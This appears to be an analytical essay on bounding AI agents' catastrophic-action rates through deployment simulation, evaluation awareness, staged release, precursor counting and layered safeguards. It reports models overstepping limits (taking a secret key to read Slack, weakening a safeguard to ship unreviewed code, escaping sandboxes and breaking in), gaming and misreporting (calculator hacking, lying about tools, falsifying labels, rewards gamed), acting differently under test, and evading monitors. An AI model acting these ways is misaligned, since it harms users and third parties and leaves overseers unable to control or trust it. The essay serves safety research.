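OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast rates with real rates across 60 pairs of a category and a release. The two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is weaker evidence of the simulation's accuracy than it seems, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. A forecaster who knows only which ones are common will get a high correlation. On the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates.

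Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. OpenAI's existing method uses "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. It covers only nine categories of disallowed content, so the two methods can be compared 27 times over three releases. In 13 of these comparisons, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the method predicted no change. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

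The simulation did not clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. If a forecast is p and the observed share is s, the score is

−s · log p − (1 − s) · log(1 − p)

and lower is better. The simulation scored better than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about 66% of the time.

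A few behaviours account for most of the difference. The table shows rates per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one response from the model.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
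| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the old rate. Its estimate was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Grouping the categories this way favours the simulation, because the old rate is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group. A developer also can't know before release which group a behaviour will fall into.

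The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The rate was forecast to fall by more than 80%, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to its own users' conversations. This removed any difference in what users asked, but most of the error remained, so that part must have come from the simulated environment. They suspect that their software for generating responses differed from the live product's, and have since fixed the difference. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

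The simulation was more useful for discovering calculator hacking than for forecasting it. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 responses would have found it before release. However, this is only one example, the behaviour was fairly common, and Williams and colleagues ran the audit in retrospect.

Even a perfect forecast of the average rate would not show how the rate changes over time. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than from one model to the next, so a rate can become outdated without a new model. Updates to the standing instructions may explain part of the weekly variation.

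### A rate per turn is not a rate per task

The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations covered about 700,000 turns. Williams and colleagues assume that it finds every new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times. A kind with a rate of 1 in 35,000 turns would occur 20 times on average, and the chance of it occurring fewer than ten times is only 0.5%. If there are at most ten unknown kinds, they could rule out new misbehaviour above that rate with 95% confidence. Under the same assumptions, a simulation of 200,000 turns could rule out only rates above 1 in 10,000 turns.

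OpenAI's shorter account gives a different limit, saying the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 200,000 messages, behaviour at that rate would appear once on average, which is enough to notice it but not to estimate its rate.

Suppose a task takes 20 turns, and a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 35,000 turns. The behaviour affects 1 task in 1,750 if it never occurs twice in the same task, but only 1 in 35,000 if it occurs in every turn of an affected task. Misbehaviour too rare for the audit to detect could therefore affect more than 1 in 10,000 tasks.

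Most of the 20 behaviours are also far from catastrophic, so their rates don't measure how often a model would do something catastrophic. A model that lies about a tool in only 0.2% of its responses could still delete a database.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. For failures this rare, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. But if a new model has abilities that its predecessor lacked, old conversations may never prompt it to use them.

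### Agents with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because a run can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, websites and other services. They may have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems would risk the harm the tester wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. It had access to the original run and read-only access to network services. It could also search a database of past tool calls and their results, and run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time.

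Researchers tested the simulator on about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees. A language model judge saw a real and a simulated ending to the same run and had to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated ending half the time. It did so in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no extra help, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all the extra help. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

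OpenAI used the method on Astra before its release in September 2026. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed the final turn of the same 54,218 Codex tasks, and a monitor graded the severity of the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 means the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan.

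| Model | Tasks flagged at level 3 | Rate | Flags at level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 | 1 in 743 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 1 in 1,595 | 0 |

Astra's rate is about six times the limit of 1 in 10,000, but it is based on 34 cases that a monitor flagged as objectionable, many of which wouldn't count as catastrophic. In one case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages while investigating duplicate notifications. In another, it changed a safeguard so that it could release unreviewed code. If five or fewer of the 34 were catastrophic, the estimated rate would be below the limit.

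The monitor raised no level 4 flags, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on their rate. The bound covers only what the monitor can detect in the final turn of OpenAI employees' tasks, run with simulated tools. It excludes earlier turns, which also carry risk, and tasks whose files OpenAI could not recover. OpenAI considers the results more useful for judging risk inside the company than for measuring safety among customers.

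The simulation was also less realistic this time, with the judge picking Astra's simulated ending as the real one in 42.6% of cases. Astra had fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials, which could matter more than the overall figure at a firm that keeps passwords in its files.

### Public conversations

Outside auditors can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public set of conversations whose users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They had three GPT-5 models write new endings to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for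 guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of those rates. Grading without seeing the models' reasoning, as an outside auditor would usually have to, raised the average error for misalignment categories only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

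WildChat is much less useful for predicting how agents behave. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, than for the rest. These comparisons used real rates from ChatGPT, so they don't show how well public data would predict coding agents' behaviour.

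Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by how often a judge found any misalignment in their WildChat responses. For 11 models, the order was almost the same as in audits with Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations that test for severe misbehaviour. WildChat may therefore measure something that also matters in severe cases. But Petri's overall scores may also mostly reflect common, minor failures. If so, a good score would be weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

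### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each record as a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others will grade or monitor it.

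| Source of the runs | Classified as a test | States that it is an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The separate copy recognised nearly every conventional test, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions, but it could barely distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. The figures in the other columns are lower because a model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily consider the possibility while working.

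Newer models also show evaluation awareness in simulations. When Astra replayed the Codex tasks, its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the original runs, which used a mix of models. Astra may be more prone to evaluation awareness in general, or it may have detected flaws in the simulated tools. In tests for deception and sabotage by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra expressed awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest setting.

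Other developers see the same pattern. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 expresses significantly more awareness of being tested than earlier models did, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". Anthropic also says that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always put this awareness into words, so a search of its reasoning would miss some cases.

A clean test provides less evidence if the model shows awareness that it is being tested. Suppose a model does so in 50.6% of 29,956 clean runs. If the tester discards those runs because the model might have behaved well only for the test, about 14,800 remain. The upper bound on the rate of catastrophic behaviour then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 4,900, and getting back to 1 in 10,000 would take about 60,600 runs in total. If the model shows awareness in only 9.6% of the runs, the bound is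 about 1 in 9,000.

This calculation assumes that the discarded runs are no riskier than the others. They may well be riskier, because an exposed password or an easy chance to cheat makes a task look like a test. If every dangerous task is recognisable as a test, only runs on harmless tasks remain, and a bound calculated from them doesn't cover the dangerous ones.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

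OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of its tests for blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime because Claude Haiku 4.5 so often recognised them as tests, according to a passage the software developer Willison quotes on his blog. Anthropic had seen the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first model for which Leike reports an "essentially 0" rate of agentic misalignment. Awareness of being tested may therefore explain part of the improvement.

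Researchers can test whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested by suppressing the pattern in its activations that represents this awareness. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, a blogger who reviews system cards, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour in that model, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar result. Suppression hardly changed deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and the model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without suppression.

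These results suggest that awareness of being tested makes the models look somewhat safer than they are, but that most of their good behaviour doesn't depend on it. Anthropic offers another explanation, that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how a model spots attempted misuse. Suppressing the question would then make the model worse at this without revealing how it behaves in real use. thezvi adds that suppression reduced the model's expressed awareness but in some measurements hardly affected its unexpressed awareness, so the experiments may understate the effect of awareness.

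Awareness of being tested may affect comparisons between models less than it affects the rates themselves. In the simulated Codex tasks, Astra had 53% fewer flags at level 3 than Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks on which neither model expressed awareness, the reduction was 57%.

In an Apollo test that simulated a research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained what harm false labels would do, and Astra falsified none. Taken at face value, this puts an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700 on the rate of falsification under those instructions. But Apollo concludes that low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because there was so much evaluation awareness and so little time for testing.

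Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse in a test than in real use. An agent may take risks because it thinks its surroundings aren't real, as a person might in a video game. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered whether its environment was fake and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded they were simulated, the test would overstate the danger. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the system card.

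An agent can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking actions outside their scope. Reckless behaviour in an obvious simulation is therefore still a warning sign, especially if the agent sometimes makes this mistake.

### Choosing when to misbehave

*Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) finds that frontier models can take an action at very low rates when instructed to. Testers therefore can't assume that deliberate misbehaviour would be frequent enough to show up, although the finding doesn't show that models are inclined to use this ability.

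An agent that deliberately acts harmfully in 1 run in 100,000, both in tests and in use, would usually pass the test of 29,956 runs. In a service that handles a million tasks a day, it would act harmfully about ten times a day. The test's conclusion that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would still be correct. But deliberate harm may do more damage than an accident, so a buyer might want a lower limit, which would require a longer test.

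The upper bound fails if the agent misbehaves more often in use than in the test. An agent that acts harmfully only when it is confident that nobody is testing it would pass a test of any length. To detect such an agent, the tester needs a test that the agent can't tell apart from real use, or evidence that doesn't depend on how the agent chose to behave.

### Reasoning records and model internals

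Many models write out their reasoning before they act. These records can show a tester whether a model behaved well because it noticed the test, and whether it deleted something by mistake or as part of a plan. Several graders in Deployment Simulation depend on these records.

Records of models' reasoning are becoming less informative. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is often shorter than Sol's and more often leaves out evidence of misbehaviour. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI told models, for example, to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words when reasoning. In reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Transformer points out that Astra's true rate of evaluation awareness may be even higher than measured, since Astra puts less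 into words.

Records of a model's actions partly make up for this loss. In a sealed environment, OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage copies of the company's internal services without alerting a monitor. Astra was substantially better than Sol at evading monitors that saw only the model's reasoning. But it almost never evaded a monitor that saw the full run and was set to flag anything suspicious. OpenAI's everyday monitoring system was less reliable, and sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team.

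For many catastrophic actions, the detector may not need the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive actions are often incriminating enough by themselves, and a missing database shows up regardless of what the agent wrote before deleting it. Reasoning matters more for detecting subtle sabotage, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, which can look like an honest mistake. It also matters for interpreting runs with no harmful action.

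Studying a model's internal activations could reveal what its reasoning leaves out. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 indicates that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, it is aware that they are transgressive. This is evidence that such actions are not simply mistakes, and it suggests that an activation monitor might be able to flag them as they happen. OpenAI is also investigating such monitors, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls for ways to audit alignment beyond reading the model's reasoning.

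A tester could use a similar signal to find the clean runs in which the model silently recognised the test, but would need to know how often the signal misses such runs. This is hard to measure because silent awareness leaves no record in the text. Using more models as judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that many of Anthropic's evaluators belong to the same model family as the model under test, so agreement among the evaluators may reflect shared assumptions.

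## What evidence would bound the rate for one model after another?

Developers replace their models every few months. A developer that spends $9 million on 29,956 clean runs may have to spend it again within the year, unless some of the evidence about the old model also applies to the new one.

### Why a clean record doesn't carry over

A model's successor is trained differently, and even small differences in training can change behaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. Results from a test finished just before those three days would not have applied to the model that came out of them.

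To test how far training can shift behaviour, Anthropic later trained an Opus-class model on 80 flawed environments, which are training tasks that a model can pass by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training.

New abilities also create new ways to fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was trained for long-running tasks and used by a limited group of employees. It failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and restored limited access.

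Newer models are not always better behaved. In OpenAI's pre-release tests, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a model that behaves exactly like its predecessor can have a different per-task rate if users give it new tools or riskier work.

### When past evidence counts

Reliability engineers face a similar problem when they want to reuse a component in a new plant. A "proven in use" argument lets them count its past service if the version is the same, the operating conditions are close enough, the hours of service are known and failures were reliably recorded. If anything differs, they have to analyse the difference and test whatever it could affect. A developer could meet these conditions when offering an unchanged agent to more customers of the same kind, but not after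 retraining it, because the version would be new.

In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) set conditions for extending the report to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. In its review, METR (2025) agreed that the risk from both Opus models was low, and expected it to be low for other models within the report's scope.

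Developers also compare a new model with a more capable one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not exceed the abilities of the company's most capable model. This is evidence that Opus 4.8 has no new means of causing harm, but a less capable model can still misbehave more often.

Conservative Bayesian inference, another method from reliability engineering, gives past evidence partial credit. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then calculates with the most pessimistic prior that fits them. Suppose the old model completed about 300,000 tasks without a catastrophic action, and the assessor is therefore 95% sure that its rate is below 1 in 100,000. The assessor also believes, with probability φ, that the new model is no worse. The two doubts could add up, so the probability that the new model's rate is below 1 in 100,000 may be as low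 as

θ = φ − 0.05

The most pessimistic prior puts all of θ at exactly 1 in 100,000. It puts the rest just above the limit of 1 in 10,000, where an unsafe agent is hardest to catch. After n clean runs of the new model, the probability that it meets the limit is at least

θ · (1 − 0.00001)^n / [θ · (1 − 0.00001)^n + (1 − θ) · (1 − 0.0001)^n]

| Belief that the new model is no worse (φ) | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
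|---|---|
| 50% | about 34,900 |
| 75% | about 23,300 |
| 90% | about 13,400 |
| 99% | about 2,100 |

If φ is below about 61%, using the old record doesn't reduce the number of runs needed below the plain test's 29,956. The old record also has to be much better than the limit. If the old model had completed only 30,000 clean tasks, the rate under the pessimistic prior would be exactly 1 in 10,000 in the good case and just above that in the bad case, and no number of new runs could distinguish the two cases.

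The belief φ needs evidence too. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for track records, someone with no prior opinion would need to see eight successors in a row that were no worse before putting φ at 90%. If ordinary misbehaviour indicates how models compare on catastrophic behaviour, GPT-5.5 would have ended such a series at OpenAI.

Assessors weigh past models informally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Experience with prior models" among the grounds for its first claim about sabotage. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence rested partly on the model's having already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

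Weeks of public use can include a very large number of tasks, so they provide real evidence. But they bound only the rate of incidents that somebody would have noticed, and Anthropic took until July to find break-ins that had started in April. The break-ins also show how little evidence from one model's public use applies to its successor. Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, under test conditions that Opus 4.6's public users had never created.

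### What longer tasks do to the rate

Suppose a new model is exactly as careful as the old one, but people give it longer tasks. Let λ be the hazard, the chance of a catastrophic action per hour of work, and let T be the length of a task in hours. If the hazard is constant, the per-task rate is

1 − e^(−λT), or about λT when λT is small

Now suppose that task length doubles every four months. After t months it is

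T(t) = T₀ · 2^(t/4)

Task length doubles three times in a year, so tasks become eight times as long and, if the hourly hazard stays the same, the per-task rate rises about eightfold. To hold that rate at 1 in 10,000, the developer has to cut the hourly hazard to an eighth of its starting value.

| Time | Task length | Per-task rate if the hazard stays constant | Hourly hazard needed for 1 in 10,000 per task |
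|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 hour | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| In one year | 8 hours | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 80,000 |
| In two years | 64 hours | about 1 in 157 | 1 in 640,000 |

The agent in this example is no more dangerous per hour than before. A firm that gives it 10,000 hours of work a month can expect one catastrophe a month, whether the work comes as 10,000 short tasks or 1,250 long ones. A fixed limit per task therefore becomes stricter as tasks grow longer, and a firm that cares about its total losses may prefer a limit per hour.

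Longer tasks also make testing more expensive. The tester still needs 29,956 clean runs, but after a year each run takes eight times as long. If the price of an hour of agent work stays the same, the $9 million test would cost $72 million after one year and about $575 million after two.

The eightfold figure depends on an hour of a long task being as risky as an hour of a short one. If the risk over a whole task of length T grows in proportion to T^k, the yearly increase is 8^k. The rate then rises by a factor of 2.8 with k = 0.5 and about 23 with k = 1.5. The exponent could be below 1 if most of the danger comes at the start, while the agent is still learning about its environment, or above 1 if small errors build up.

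Long tasks may also be riskier because they tend to be harder. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. But firms could split long tasks and have someone check the work between parts, or delegate shorter tasks than agents can complete. A tester can estimate k by giving the agent similar tasks that take one, two, four and eight hours and counting how often it makes a failure common enough to measure. OpenAI also recommends that tests match the length of real runs.

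### Releasing an agent in stages

A sandbox can't reproduce every task users will think of, so some of the evidence has to come from real use. But an agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will cause three catastrophes on average over 30,000 real tasks, and has a 95% chance of causing at least one.

A developer can reduce the damage by having software hold every irreversible action until a person approves it. If the agent tries to delete a live database and the reviewer refuses, the attempt counts as a failure but harms nobody. The developer can give the agent more permissions and more tasks as the bound on the rate of attempts tightens.

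Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 1 in 20 catastrophic actions, and the developer accepts about 0.3 expected catastrophes per stage. To be cautious, the developer calculates the expected number by assuming that the true rate equals the upper bound from the previous stages.

| Stage | Permissions | Clean tasks added | Expected catastrophes at the previous bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sandbox only | 3,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
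| 2 | Real tasks, with approval of irreversible actions | 7,000 | 0.35 | about 1 in 3,300 |
| 3 | The same, with more users | 20,000 | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Real tasks without approval | 3,000 | 0.3 | 1 in 11,000 |

In stage 4, the number of tasks has to fall even though the bound is tighter than in any earlier stage, because without reviewers every attempt succeeds. From then on, the developer can add only about a tenth of the running total of tasks at each stage. The developer therefore can't quickly expand both permissions and the number of tasks at once.

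If the agent attempts a catastrophic action, the bound loosens. For example, one attempt in the first 10,000 tasks gives a bound of about 1 in 2,100. The developer should decide before the release how it will respond to such an attempt.

Adding the stages together assumes that the tasks are alike and that the agent behaves the same way whether or not someone approves its actions. An agent that notices the approval step might rely on it and become less careful, or behave better because someone is watching. A more cautious developer would count only tasks completed under the current permissions, but would have to wait far longer.

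OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for its models: sandboxed research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance. The middle stage adds risk because employees can give the model access to the wider internet, Slack and internal code, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains. In August, OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence about behaviour and safeguards from smaller runs. To decide whether to advance, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. A numerical bound on attempts would make that judgment easier for outsiders to check.

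### Counting near-misses

A precursor is an event that often comes before a catastrophic action, such as an agent using a password nobody gave it. A near-miss is a catastrophic action that a safeguard or luck prevented. Both are more common than catastrophes, so a developer can count them sooner. If a is the share of tasks that contain a precursor, and c is the chance that a precursor leads to a catastrophe, then

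rate = a · c

Suppose 1 in 100 tasks contains a precursor and c, the chance that a precursor leads to a catastrophe, is also 1 in 100. The catastrophe rate is then 1 in 10,000. A sample of 2,000 tasks would contain about 20 precursors but would have only an 18% chance of containing a catastrophe. But to bound c at 1% by watching what follows each precursor, the developer needs 300 precursors without a catastrophe, which takes about 30,000 tasks. In real use, counting precursors therefore doesn't by itself reduce the number of tasks the developer needs.

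The saving comes from estimating c in a sandbox. The developer copies the state of the task just after each precursor and lets the agent continue from there, with simulated services in place of real ones. With 20 precursors in 2,000 tasks, about 570 continuations without a catastrophe would show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. But continuations of only 20 situations will resemble one another, so in practice the developer would need more precursors and more continuations.

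The formula also assumes that every catastrophe has a precursor. If some occur without warning, at a rate d, the true rate is

a · c + d

and no count of precursors says anything about d. An agent that works normally until a trigger makes it delete a database would have a low a and a high d. Developers can look for such cases by working backwards from failures they already know about. If a precursor came before all 30 of 30 known failures, nearly 10% of failures could still come without one.

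Comparing models provides another check. If the precursor is a good indicator, models with more precursors should also fail seriously more often in tests that make such failures common. In Anthropic's experiment with flawed environments, a model that had learned to cheat in training went on to attack simulated systems, which supports such a link. OpenAI reports that when its model improved on tests built from observed failures, it also behaved more safely in use. Neither result gives a value for c.

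The link may not hold for every type of catastrophe. METR found overreach and deception on hard tasks, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. Counting agents that cheat on hard tasks may therefore reveal little about the risk of a takeover.

Training can also break the link between precursors and catastrophes. If a developer penalises the use of unauthorised passwords until it becomes ten times rarer, but the model deletes databases as often as before, c has risen tenfold. A developer who kept using the old c would wrongly report that deletions had become ten times rarer. Developers should therefore estimate c again for each new model and keep some precursors out of training.

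Precursors help only if someone acts on them. Before the Hugging Face attack, a security alert had led OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board. In September 2026, a model in training used a flaw in the network's address system to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this time the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

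### Safeguards outside the model

Backups, monitors and approval steps change the quantity that the developer has to bound. A customer cares about the rate of actual harm, which depends on the agent and on everything that could stop it. With a monitor and a sandbox, the rate is

P(attempt) · P(monitor misses it, given an attempt) · P(sandbox fails, given a missed attempt)

Each probability takes the earlier failures into account, so the developer can multiply average failure rates instead only if the failures are independent.

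Reliability engineers have a simple model for failures that are not. Suppose each of k safeguards fails with probability q, and a fraction β of those failures has a shared cause that disables all of them at once. The chance that all of them fail is then

βq + ((1 − β) · q)^k, for k of 2 or more

| Safeguards, each failing 1 time in 100 | If failures are independent | If a tenth of failures are shared |
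|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 |

The third safeguard adds almost nothing if the safeguards share a tenth of their failures. The developer would gain more by finding and removing the shared cause.

A capable agent may itself be the shared cause, since an agent skilled enough to leave its sandbox may also know how to switch off the monitor. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, which suggests that current models would find it much harder to defeat the monitors.

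METR and Redwood Research found an exploit at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI later patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

A safeguard can also be off without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report of that name, mentions a classifier gap that Anthropic overlooked for eleven months. If a monitor misses 1% of attempts when it works but is silently off 5% of the time, it misses about 6% overall. Measuring the failure rate only while the monitor is working would give about a sixth of the overall rate.

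Some evidence about safeguards carries over from one model to the next. If a backup can restore a database that one model deleted, it should also work when another model deletes it, provided the new model can't reach the backup. Evidence about monitors and sandboxes may not carry over, because a more capable agent may find weaknesses that its predecessor missed. OpenAI therefore has teams of its strongest models try to escape its sandboxes and reach the live internet.

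OpenAI has also replayed the Hugging Face attack against its new monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the original break-in. That would have been early enough to intervene. But at 95% confidence, one detection in one trial is compatible with a system that misses up to 95% of such attacks. OpenAI also designed the system after studying this same attack.

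### What developers and governments ask for

Other industries present this kind of evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for an agent could combine a bound on attempts with evidence about each safeguard and about the causes of failure that safeguards share.

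In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because new abilities keep making models more complex. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the main guidelines are to avoid rewarding cheating, set thresholds for evaluation awareness that block further progress, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and automatically pause a run when a monitor raises a serious alert. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow them all and still lack evidence about how the model behaves on customers' tasks.

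These proposals and the developers' existing standards set requirements in words rather than as a rate per task. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks of highly capable models. Anthropic's August report also rates risk in words, and it raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A reader can tell that the estimated risk rose, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold.

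Developers have a reasonable case for describing some risks in words rather than numbers. Nobody can run 29,956 trials to see whether a model subtly undermines safety research in ways that matter years later, and a precise figure for that risk would mostly reflect the assumptions behind it. This argument is much weaker for events that developers can define and count, such as deleted databases or break-ins at outside companies.

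The most prominent numerical proposal so far would limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, not how often it behaves catastrophically. OpenAI proposed these industry-wide limits on 30 November 2026, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and the first would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor their models.

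Perplexity measures ability, so two models with the same score could delete databases at very different rates. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that scores are hard to compare between companies and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures. However, the proposal does address a practical obstacle to long tests. A developer that delays a release to collect evidence falls behind its competitors, but common standards would impose the same delay on all of them.

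Legal requirements also cover changes to a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its obligations under California and EU law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its reports on a model if further training changes the model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. It must also review the reports on its most capable models at least every six months to see if they need updating. Six months is a long time if task length doubles every four months, because tasks would become 2.8 times as long between reviews.

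Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing numbers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to selected models and internal records, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement. One claim Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Its findings could be used to bound the rate of such attempts if it also published the number of runs and the detector's sensitivity. For example, if a detector that catches half of all attempts found none in ten million independent runs, the rate would be bounded at about 1 in 1.7 million.

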